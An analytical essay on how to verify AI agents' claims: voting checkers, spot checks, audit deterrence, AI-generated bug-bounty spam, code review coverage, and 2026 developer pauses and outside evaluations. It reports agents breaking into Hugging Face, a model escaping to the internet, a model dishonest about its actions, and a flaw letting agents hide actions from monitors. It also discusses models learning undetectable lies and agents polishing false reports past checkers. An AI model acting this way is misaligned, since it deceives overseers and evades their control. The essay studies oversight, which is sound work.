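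Security reports cost more per claim to check. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate that each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time (a maintainer looks after a software project). At $60 an hour, that is $120 to $480 per claim.

### Repeated checking by vote

If one cheap check isn't reliable enough, a user can run it many times and count the votes. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, combine voting with fresh attempts:

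1. A model writes a response.
2. Each of n checkers, usually copies of one model, judges it separately.
3. If at least k approve, the system releases the response. Otherwise the first model writes a new one, and the vote starts again.

The checkers can disagree because language models choose their words partly at random. If each checker approves a given response with probability x, the chance that the response passes is

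P(x) = Σ C(n, i) xⁱ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. Let b be the share of responses that are bad, and let g and w be the checkers' approval rates for good and bad ones. If one vote costs t times as much as writing a response, then

- share of released responses that are bad = bP(w) / [bP(w) + (1 − b)P(g)]
- cost per released response = (1 + nt) / [bP(w) + (1 − b)P(g)]

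Suppose each checker approves 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, and the system accepts a response if at least half of the checkers approve it. With more checkers, a good response becomes almost certain to pass. Each added checker raises the cost by a constant amount and cuts the chance that a bad response passes by a roughly constant factor, so that chance falls exponentially as spending rises.

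Watts and Sokol tested this on a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini usually solved until the user insisted on a wrong answer. It then gave a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, and each vote cost 29% as much as an answer. With six checkers, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The formula had predicted 15.5%. (The stated threshold is four approvals, but the predictions match a threshold of three.)

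In a second test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. Without checks, it revealed the password in 11 of 50 attempts. With six checkers, 3.2% of the released responses revealed it, and the system wrongly rejected only one safe response.

The formula treats all bad responses as equally easy to spot. When Watts and Sokol allowed for some being more convincing than others, the estimated cost of reliability rose considerably. On the maths problem, cutting failures tenfold required extra spending of 9.9 times the cost of an unchecked answer, instead of 3.8. They still estimate that failures could fall to one in a trillion at 109 times the original cost. But they extrapolated that figure from at most 100 sampled answers, which would probably not include a convincing wrong answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

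The paper states that its exponential result holds only if the response with the highest approval rate is safe. This condition can fail when checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of an agent's reports are false, and one in 50 of those false reports is so convincing that checkers approve it 95% of the time, as often as a true one. More votes can eliminate the other false reports but not these, so about 0.1% of released reports remain false however much the user spends.

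If checkers approve convincing false reports more often than true ones, requiring more approvals increases the share of released reports that are false. For example, if each checker approves convincing false reports 99% of the time and true ones 95% of the time, and the user requires 98 approvals out of 100, then 92% of the convincing false reports pass but only 12% of the true ones. The share of released reports that are false rises to about 0.8%, eight times what it would be if checkers approved both kinds equally often.

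Using checkers from different companies may not help much. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three frontier models discussed earlier, even an unlimited number of checkers would be worth only about 1.8 independent judges (1 / 0.56, by the same approximation).

When the response is a report on work the agent has already done, fresh attempts also risk selecting the most persuasive version of the report, because the agent can keep rewriting it until the checkers approve. The user should require the agent to redo the work as well, since rewriting a claim that all tests pass doesn't fix a failing test.

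### What spot checks can find

Suppose a user checks a random 10% of claims, and a check exposes a lie 80% of the time. The user then has an 8% chance of catching each lie. If catches are independent, the user misses all k lies with probability 0.92ᵏ.

| Number of lies | Chance that all escape | Coverage needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | Impossible |
| 10 | 43% | 32% |
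| 30 | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 3.7% |

Spot checks will probably miss a single lie, but they will probably expose an agent that lies habitually. Such an agent gets away with 11.5 lies on average before the first one is caught. Catching it helps only if the user then responds, for instance by checking its earlier claims or replacing it.

A spot check that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the user checks 100 random claims and finds nothing wrong, up to 3.7% of all claims could still be false at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 37 in a set of 1,000.

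The table also understates the risk if one agent's lies resemble each other. A catch rate of 80% could mean that the checker catches every lie from four agents in five and none from the fifth, however many it tells. Then the chance that an agent's thirty lies all escape is 23% instead of 8%.

The agent must also be unable to predict the sample, so the user should choose it at random after the agent has reported.

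For a claim that could hide a disaster, such as a report that a backup exists, the user should compare the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Suppose one such report in 10,000 is a lie that would cost $1 million. Checking every report prevents an average loss of $80 per report, so it is worthwhile if each check costs less than $80. Checking a tenth of them prevents an average loss of only $8 per report.

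### Audits as a deterrent

Spot checks might do more good than the table suggests if the prospect of a check discourages lying. Economists have studied this since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Authorities can then save money by inspecting less often and making the penalty more severe.

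The same reasoning gives the penalty for a lie. Say a successful lie gains G, and a lie that a check exposes gains nothing and costs a penalty M. With an 8% chance of exposure, lying doesn't pay if

0.92 × G < 0.08 × M

so the penalty has to exceed 11.5 times the gain. If the liar keeps the gain even when caught, the figure is 12.5.

In general, with coverage c and catch rate r, deterrence requires c × r > G / (G + M). At a catch rate of 80%, the user needs the following coverage:

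| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | No coverage is enough |
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 11.5 | 10% |
| 49 | 2.5% |

A user who rejects the false claims she catches may protect herself from them, but unless she also penalizes the agent, it loses nothing by lying and has no reason to stop.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize true claims as well as false ones. If the check wrongly flags 4% of true claims and the claimant receives the same penalty each time, the penalty has to be 12.1 times the gain from a false claim. If the check flagged true claims as often as false ones, no penalty would deter false claims.

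*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models an investor who can learn what a borrower earned only by paying for an audit. If the investor can't audit at random, the best contract sets a fixed repayment and triggers an audit only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. A borrower who repays in full needs no audit, because borrowers gain nothing by falsely claiming they can pay. By the same logic, if an AI agent is rewarded for finished work, its admissions of failure would usually need less checking than its claims of success.

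Townsend noted that random audits could be cheaper still. Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) developed the idea and found that the best schemes can also reward people whom an audit shows to have been honest. The reward gives people more reason to tell the truth without a harsher penalty for lying.

This assumes that the auditor will keep auditing. If audits deter every lie, the auditor finds none and is tempted to stop paying for audits. An automated system that selects claims at a fixed rate is less likely to stop than a manager who needs to cut a budget.

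### What could count as a penalty for an AI agent

A developer can penalise an agent by lowering its reward during reinforcement learning. This training reinforces behaviour that earns a higher average reward, so the inequality can apply even if the model doesn't fear the penalty. If a false "done" earns one point when nobody catches it, and checks expose 8% of such claims, the penalty must exceed 11.5 points for false claims to lose points on average.

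Such training also favours the lies that checks miss. If the model learns to tell only lies that the checker catches 20% of the time, the chance of exposure at 10% coverage falls to 2%, and the necessary penalty rises to 49 points. Large penalties make false alarms more damaging, since a model could learn to avoid true claims that the checker tends to reject.

After training, it is much less clear that a penalty would deter anything. An operator can shut the agent down, take away its permissions or check all of its later work. These measures protect the user, but they deter the agent only if it expects them and acts to avoid them. A coding agent whose model doesn't learn from the session may behave the same way next time.

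Deterrence also fails when an agent has enough to gain from a lie. An agent that could use one false report to escape its operator's control might face no penalty afterwards. Many false reports are errors, and a penalty can't deter an agent from a mistake it doesn't know it is making. Penalties during training might still encourage the agent to check its claims before reporting them.

The penalty can fall on a company instead of the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information its chatbot gave a customer, as Observer recounts. A company that must pay for such errors has a reason to check its agent's claims. It also fits Becker's model better than the agent does, because it can estimate the cost of being caught and change its behaviour.

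### When claims cost almost nothing to make

Bug bounties show what can happen when false claims carry no penalty and checking them takes a lot of work. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its software. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting most new reports to its programme for open-source software. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement reproduced in ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026).

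The pause covers flaws in the products themselves. Google still accepts reports about how it builds and distributes the software, such as leaked passwords for publishing it. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Google had first tried to make the checks easier. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026), the company warned in March of a surge in AI-generated bug reports. Some contained made-up accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others described real mistakes in code that never runs. To assess the second kind, a reviewer has to confirm that the mistake exists and also work out whether it matters.

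In *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, Rudra (2026) describes the stricter rules that followed. For memory errors in its two most important groups of projects, Google required the submitter either to reproduce the bug with one of its existing automated tests or to point to a fix that the project had already accepted. This shifts work from the reviewer to the submitter, so the reviewer needs to do only a quick check. In April, Google also stopped paying for product flaws in less important projects. The pause came six months later, so these measures evidently didn't solve the problem, although the proof rule had covered only memory errors.

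The submitters' incentives help explain why. Under Google's earlier rules, a product flaw in a flagship project earned between $500 and $7,500. If an AI system can write a report for $1, and 5% of such reports earn $500, each one brings in $25 on average. The sender pays nothing more if a report is invalid, so checking every report wouldn't stop people from sending them. A $27 deposit, refunded only if the report was valid, would make these reports unprofitable, but it would also discourage some honest newcomers.

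Meanwhile, each check still took hours. Axios reports that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, whereas some now receive hundreds at once. At Axios's estimate of two to eight hours per report, one person would need between 10 and 40 working weeks to check 200 of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. If each report took at least two hours, curl's reviewers would have spent at least 40 hours for every real flaw they confirmed. Many bad reports probably take less time to dismiss, but curl still closed its bounty programme in January 2026.

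Other programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for others, more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The team behind the website software TYPO3 ended its programme too, because its budget had run out and reviewing the reports took too much of its security staff's time, as it explains in *bug bounty program discontinued*.

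True reports can also overwhelm reviewers. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that another of the company's bounty programmes now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. Even accurate duplicates waste reviewers' time. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, paused for a different reason. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, its operator HackerOne said that discoveries had outgrown the capacity to fix them. Making reports easier to check would have done little to solve that problem.

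Spot checks work poorly for a bounty programme, because an ignored report might describe a flaw that an attacker will find. It is better to require evidence that software can test. For some of its other bounties, Google now prefers short reports with little more than a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the bug), according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

A company that runs its own agents has more control than a bounty programme. It can limit how many claims they make, require a reproducer with each one and keep the records of their work. Keverenge notes that Google's agent PageBreak has found more than 500 flaws of one type in the company's web applications, even as outside reports became too expensive to check.

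## Whether competition reduces checking

Google stopped accepting most bug reports because it couldn't keep up with them, not because a rival had stopped first. But competition could also lead firms to check less. A company that checks its agents' work has higher costs and delivers later than one that doesn't. If customers prefer the cheaper or faster product, the company may have to cut its checks to keep them.

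To test whether competition reduces checking, a researcher has to separate competition from other causes. A team may check less because it has too few reviewers, only one person works on the project, a change looks too small to check, or software now does the checking.

### Why firms might check too little

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents can do more work than people can check. The model ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 for the easiest to i = 1 for the hardest. Each task has two costs:

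- cost of automating = i / K
- cost of checking = w × t / S

K is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. An expert earns a wage w and has experience S. The time it takes to discover a mistake, t, can be milliseconds for a programming error that software detects or years for an investment in a start-up. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it. A firm gives a task to an agent if automating it costs less than w. It can afford to check the result if the check costs less than B, the most it is willing to spend.

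Computing power can grow much faster than human experience. Suppose agents can affordably do the easiest 40% of tasks, and people can affordably check the easiest 50%. People can then check everything the agents do. If computing power doubles, agents can do 80% of tasks, but people can still check only 50%. Coverage falls from 100% to 62.5%, although no firm has cut its budget for checks. (This assumes that mistakes take longer to appear in tasks that are harder to automate.)

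Coverage could fall further if automation leaves people with less experience. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and from practice in simulations, and they lose it at a steady rate. If agents take over half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. In the example, people could then check only the easiest 25% of tasks.

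Catalini and colleagues also argue that firms don't pay for all the harm that unchecked work does. A firm in their model chooses B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

where C(B) is its spending on checks, L the amount of work its agents do, s(B) the share of that work it verifies, and τ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the agents' goals match people's. The firm pays a price ℓ for each unit of harmful unverified work, for example through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. If ℓ is zero, it has no reason to spend more than the minimum.

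Suppose a firm's unchecked work would do $100,000 of harm, and checking a share s of it costs $50,000 × s², because the firm does the easiest checks first. If the firm pays for all the harm, its cheapest option is to check everything. If it pays for only 30% of the harm, its cheapest option is to check 30% of the work. It then spends $4,500 on checks and pays for $21,000 of harm, while other people bear the remaining $49,000. The total cost is $74,500, compared with $50,000 if the firm had checked everything.

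This formula doesn't include the number of rivals, so a monopoly that paid for 30% of the harm would also check 30% of its work. Firms can therefore check too little even without competition, and a low level of checking doesn't show that competition caused it.

The formula also implies that a firm with more agents should check a larger share of their work, since it has more harm to prevent. This assumes that C(B) doesn't rise with the amount of work, but in code review, twice as many pull requests take roughly twice as many hours to read.

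### How competition could make firms check less

Competition affects checking more when customers can't tell which sellers check their work. Catalini and colleagues expect cheap, unchecked work to crowd out careful work in such a market. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang term for unreliable used cars.

For example, suppose an agent can do a job for $2, and a check that catches every error costs $3 more. One unchecked job in ten contains an error that costs the customer $50, an average of $5 per job. Customers who could tell which jobs were checked would prefer a checked job at $5 to an unchecked one at $2, because errors bring the average cost of the unchecked job to $7. If they can't tell, a seller who charges $5 loses them to one who charges $2.

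Competition itself can reduce checking when customers cannot tell sellers apart. Checking costs $3 per job. A single seller with the same customers would gain $2 per job by checking, because once customers learned how often its jobs failed, they would pay $5 less for unchecked work. But if a hundred sellers of equal size look alike, customers learn only the average failure rate. One seller's checks still cost it $3 per job but raise the price customers will pay by only about five cents, because they prevent just a hundredth of all failures.

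This argument applies best to markets with many anonymous sellers, and less well to the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, because their customers know which company made the model. Catalini and colleagues describe these companies as being in a race, where a developer that cares about staying ahead of its rivals accepts less alignment than all the developers would choose together. They only sketch the race argument and leave a full treatment to a later version of the paper.

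Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that the researchers also think competitive pressure gives some companies a motive to deploy systems before people have fully checked them. The theory makes this plausible, but its formulas don't show how strong the effect is.

### Safety budgets and safety techniques

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways to make a developer's AI safer. The developer can use better techniques, which shift the frontier between safety and usefulness, or increase its safety budget (the usefulness it is willing to give up), which moves it along that frontier.

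Competition mainly affects how much time a developer has for checks. Redwood describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that cares about the right risks but has a competitor a year behind, and believes it would be disastrous if the competitor caught up. Such a developer can use some of its lead for checks, and it will choose the ones that reduce risk most for the delay they cause. If the competitor were only a month behind, the developer would have much less time for checks.

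Spending on checks is a poor measure of how much a developer checks. Suppose monitoring all of an agent's work would add 20% to its computing costs, and the developer is willing to add 10%. The developer can then monitor half of the work. If competition halves this budget but a better technique halves the cost of monitoring, the developer can still monitor half of the work while spending half as much. Without the competition, it could have used the better technique to monitor all of the work.

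Redwood also points out that progress in AI capabilities can increase a developer's safety budget. If each further gain in speed is worth less than the last, a faster developer loses less by slowing down. Redwood expects this effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to other companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

This reasoning assumes that developers choose the checks that add the most safety for what the developers give up. Redwood thinks they often won't when under pressure from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its employees will choose whatever calms them while giving up the least. Outside assessors have to focus on risks they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, partly according to what outsiders can verify, and companies may lobby to change them.

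A law might require a person to approve every pull request. A company could comply by having someone click "approve" without reading the code. Recorded coverage would be 100%, but the catch rate would be close to zero. Under competitive pressure, a company might first cut the checks that outsiders can't see.

Redwood therefore favours techniques that still work when the company using them isn't sincerely trying to make them work, and that outsiders can evaluate. A test with planted false claims qualifies because an outsider can run it.

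### Why competition could increase checking

In the market with $2 jobs, a seller could promise to pay the customer $50 for any error. An unchecked job would then cost the seller $7 on average, including the payments, while a checked one would cost $5. Customers would still choose the cheapest offer, which would now come from a seller that checks. Competition can therefore lead to more checking if sellers have to pay for their mistakes.

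Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to sell guaranteed results in this way, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They also expect customers to pay more for work with a reliable record of how the seller produced it, such as signed logs. A firm that has settled many disputes knows more about how agents fail, so it can check new work more cheaply than a newcomer.

The law can have the same effect as a guarantee, as in the Air Canada chatbot case. In the model, the budget for checks rises when failures cost more. Catalini and colleagues expect expert checkers mostly where failures are already expensive, such as in healthcare, finance and defence.

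Guarantees and lawsuits work less well when harm takes years to appear or nobody can trace its source. Catalini and colleagues also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks from very capable AI. Even for smaller risks, insurers need incident reports and records of what agents did before they can set a price.

A firm under pressure may also switch to cheaper checks rather than do fewer of them. In the model, using AI to check AI makes more tasks affordable to check, so measured coverage rises. But if the checker and the agent make the same mistakes, the checks catch a smaller share of false claims. A firm could then report more checking than before while letting more false claims through.

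### Review coverage in software projects

Code review is the best place to look for an effect, because public projects record who commented on each pull request. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent to those written without one, in the same projects over the same period. They counted how many of each kind the projects merged without a comment or review from any person other than the author.

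| Author's earlier contribution to the code | Written with AI: no outside review | Written without AI: no outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of contributors | 61% | 15% |
| Lower half of contributors | 58% | 23% |
| None | 87% | 23% |
| All authors | 79% | 20% |

These percentages come from the paper's counts of merged pull requests. The abstract says that about 80% of AI-assisted requests from newcomers (people with no earlier code in the project) had no explicit review, but the counts give 87% for newcomers (11,817 of 13,618) and 79% for all authors. Newcomers' merged AI-assisted requests took an average of about four hours to close, compared with 3.7 days for newcomers who didn't use AI.

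The difference is large, but it may overstate how much code went unchecked. A maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without a comment leaves no review on record. The author may also have read the agent's code before submitting it, and Gao and colleagues exclude authors' comments on their own requests.

Among merged pull requests that agents submitted under their own accounts, only 1.7% had no comment or review from a person. When a developer asks an agent for code and the agent submits it, the developer's comments count as outside review, but they don't count if she submits the same code herself. Part of the gap between 79% and 1.7% may therefore reflect whose account submitted the work.

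Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI for easy jobs that need little review, but they didn't investigate the causes. They also note that one person can have several usernames, so some apparent newcomers may be established contributors. The data don't measure competition, and many open-source projects have no product to sell.

Solo work seems to explain a good deal of the limited checking. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests made by agents from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, made any fixes and merged it. The share rises to nearly nine in ten when it includes cases where one person reviewed the work and left it unchanged.

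A heavy load of agent work can't explain most of these cases, since the median project had only one or two agent pull requests in three months. Single-reviewer work was also the norm in small teams with more than 30 such requests. Developers may find it convenient to handle an agent's work alone, or may have nobody else to ask. Projects merged requests with one reviewer about as often as those with several (81.2% and 80.3%), but the study didn't measure how many faults got through.

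#### Two samples from 2026

More recent figures seem to show a fall in human review. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of agents' public work on GitHub, samples merged pull requests from projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). People had reviewed 55.7% of the 230 requests from May 7 to June 5, 2026, and 45.5% of the 268 from July 16 to August 14.

If both were simple random samples, the true fall would probably be between 1 and 19 percentage points. But the mix of agents also changed, as the rates for each agent show:

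| Agent | Human review, May–June | Human review, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Jules | 37.5% | Not published |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| ZCode | Not listed | 13.3% |
| Whole sample | 55.7% | 45.5% |

The rate fell for three of the five agents that appear in both columns and rose for the other two. Their simple average fell from 55.9% to 51.7%, less than half the overall drop. The addition of ZCode, with a rate of 13.3%, could account for much of the rest. Amplifying warns that its index is still in development and that its numbers can change.

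The index counts only human reviewers, so a project that replaced a person with an AI reviewer would look like one that had stopped reviewing. It also doesn't record whether a project faced more competition in August than in May.

#### Vendors' claims

Several vendors cite a 31% rise in pull requests merged without review by either a person or an agent. The figure comes from Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which uses two years of data from 22,000 developers at companies that use the firm's analytics software. It measures the change from the two quarters in which each team used AI least to the two in which it used AI most.

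Faros doesn't give the share of merges that skipped review before the rise. If it was 10% and the reported rise is in that share, the new level is about 13%. If the rise is in the number of pull requests merged without review, some of it comes from higher output, because each developer merged 16.2% more. The share would then have risen by about 13% in relative terms, from 10% to 11.3%.

Automated review can't explain the increase, because Faros counts an agent's review as a review. Limited capacity is a more likely cause. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%, and the median time in review by 441.5%. But the comparison can't prove this, since teams' use of AI generally grew over the two years and other things may have changed too. Faros also published only the measures that correlated with AI use to a statistically significant degree, leaving out those that showed no clear change.

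Hyrax's *The Review Gap Is Now Measurable* (2026) repeats the figure and says that teams didn't decide to skip review and that no policy changed. The measures Faros describes don't include review policies, so they can't support this. Hyrax sells automated code review, which gives it an interest in blaming a shortage of human reviewers.

Hyrax also quotes figures from another vendor, LinearB, according to which teams merged only 32.7% of AI-assisted pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.5% of others. If these figures are right, they suggest that many teams respond to overload by letting AI-assisted work wait or abandoning it, instead of merging it without review.

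There is clearer evidence that human review fell at the mid-sized software company that doubled its output. Its chief technology officer may have set the output target with rivals in mind, but the study didn't measure competition. Automated review and the load on each reviewer also rose, and either could explain the fall instead.

### What AI developers have done

The companies that develop the most capable models compete openly and have made public safety promises that outsiders can compare with their actions. Most of these promises concern dangerous behaviour, not false reports, but outsiders can still learn from the comparison whether competition affects how much delay and scrutiny a developer accepts.

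In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for developing more capable models. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change links a weaker commitment directly to competition and matches Redwood's account of a developer whose safety budget depends on its lead. But it doesn't show that Anthropic checked its agents less.

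#### Pauses and monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI accepted delays in the same year. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

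A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed training its most capable models on October 1, after blocking internet access and having teams of agents try to break out. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was dishonest about its own actions.

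These decisions show that competition hadn't reduced OpenAI's safety budget to zero, but it may still have lowered it. Without rivals, OpenAI might have paused for longer, or before the incidents. Both pauses also followed security failures, which can raise a developer's safety budget by making the danger more obvious or by attracting public criticism.

OpenAI also increased its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, while it was still competing with other developers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previously concentrated on internal deployments and reinforcement learning of frontier models, where agents combined advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems, and hadn't monitored all the other work that used tools. The new system covers more of this work and passes suspicious activity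 to AI investigators that use more computing power.

However, a developer may monitor less than it thinks. On October 22, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review they did earlier in the year of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

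#### Outside evaluators

Competition between developers can also raise standards. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge for his company. A developer that refused could have looked less responsible than its competitor.

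The two companies have carried out their pledges differently. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic says it can't publish all the relevant evidence, partly because details such as its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Competition is thus one reason the public can't check the company's claims directly, and outside evaluators are a partial substitute.

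OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
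- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

OpenAI says that assessors can receive source code, training data, unreleased versions of models and other internal material, depending on what each assessment needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the agreements also restrict assessors. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones isn't neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

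These restrictions make the assessments less independent because the company being assessed controls part of the evidence. A reviewer who sees a pull request only through the agent's explanation has a similar problem. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the evaluators credible, but he thinks the terms fall short of what Altman pledged.

The difference between the pledge and the agreements fits the idea that competition works best on what outsiders can easily compare. Anyone could see whether OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise, but comparing the details of who may read which documents takes much longer. Competition for a good reputation may not have been the main cause, though. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so political pressure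 could have produced the same result.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegation about OpenAI's culture is so far only the state's claim, but if a court accepted it, that would be strong evidence that commercial pressure had weakened the company's safety work. A successful suit would also make failures more expensive, which in the model gives a firm more reason to check.

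A lack of time can weaken an outside check even when the evaluator has good access and isn't competing with anyone. Two METR staff members and another researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

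### What would show an effect of competition

A convincing study would measure the share of claims checked in the same kind of work before and after competitive pressure rose. For example, if a rival launched a product that threatened one part of a company's business but not another, researchers could compare how that share changed in each part. Without the unthreatened part, they might mistake the effect of a company-wide change, such as a new review tool, for an effect of competition.

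They would also need to measure enough other things to rule out the alternatives:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Competition | Coverage falls after a rival's launch, mainly in the part of the business under threat |
| Limited capacity | Coverage falls as the work per reviewer rises, and recovers when the company adds reviewers |
| Solo projects | Coverage is low where one person works alone, whatever rivals do |
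| Convenience | Coverage is low for small changes, even when reviewers have time |
| Automated review | Human coverage falls, but total coverage doesn't |

Some of these causes can overlap. A company might respond to a rival by doubling its output without hiring more reviewers. Coverage would then fall because the company had too few reviewers, but competition would have caused the shortage. A study that compared only periods with the same workload would miss this effect, so researchers should report the change both with and without an adjustment for workload.

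Researchers would also need about 1,560 pull requests from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 55% to 50%. Amplifying's samples had 230 and 268. A company's coverage could stay constant while its reviewers read less carefully, so researchers would also need to plant false claims and measure how many the reviewers catch.

None of the studies described above meets this standard. The study at the mid-sized software company comes closest, because it followed the same organisation for more than two years and recorded both human and automated review. But it did not measure competition, and the output target applied to every part of the company. The AI developers' pauses and agreements show how particular companies responded to incidents and public pressure, but not what share of their agents' claims they checked.

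AI developers could supply much of the missing data. Each month, a company could publish the share of its agents' claims it had checked, by type of work, and the share of planted false claims it had caught. Outsiders could then see whether either figure fell after a rival's release, though they would still need an evaluator with access to the original records to confirm the figures.
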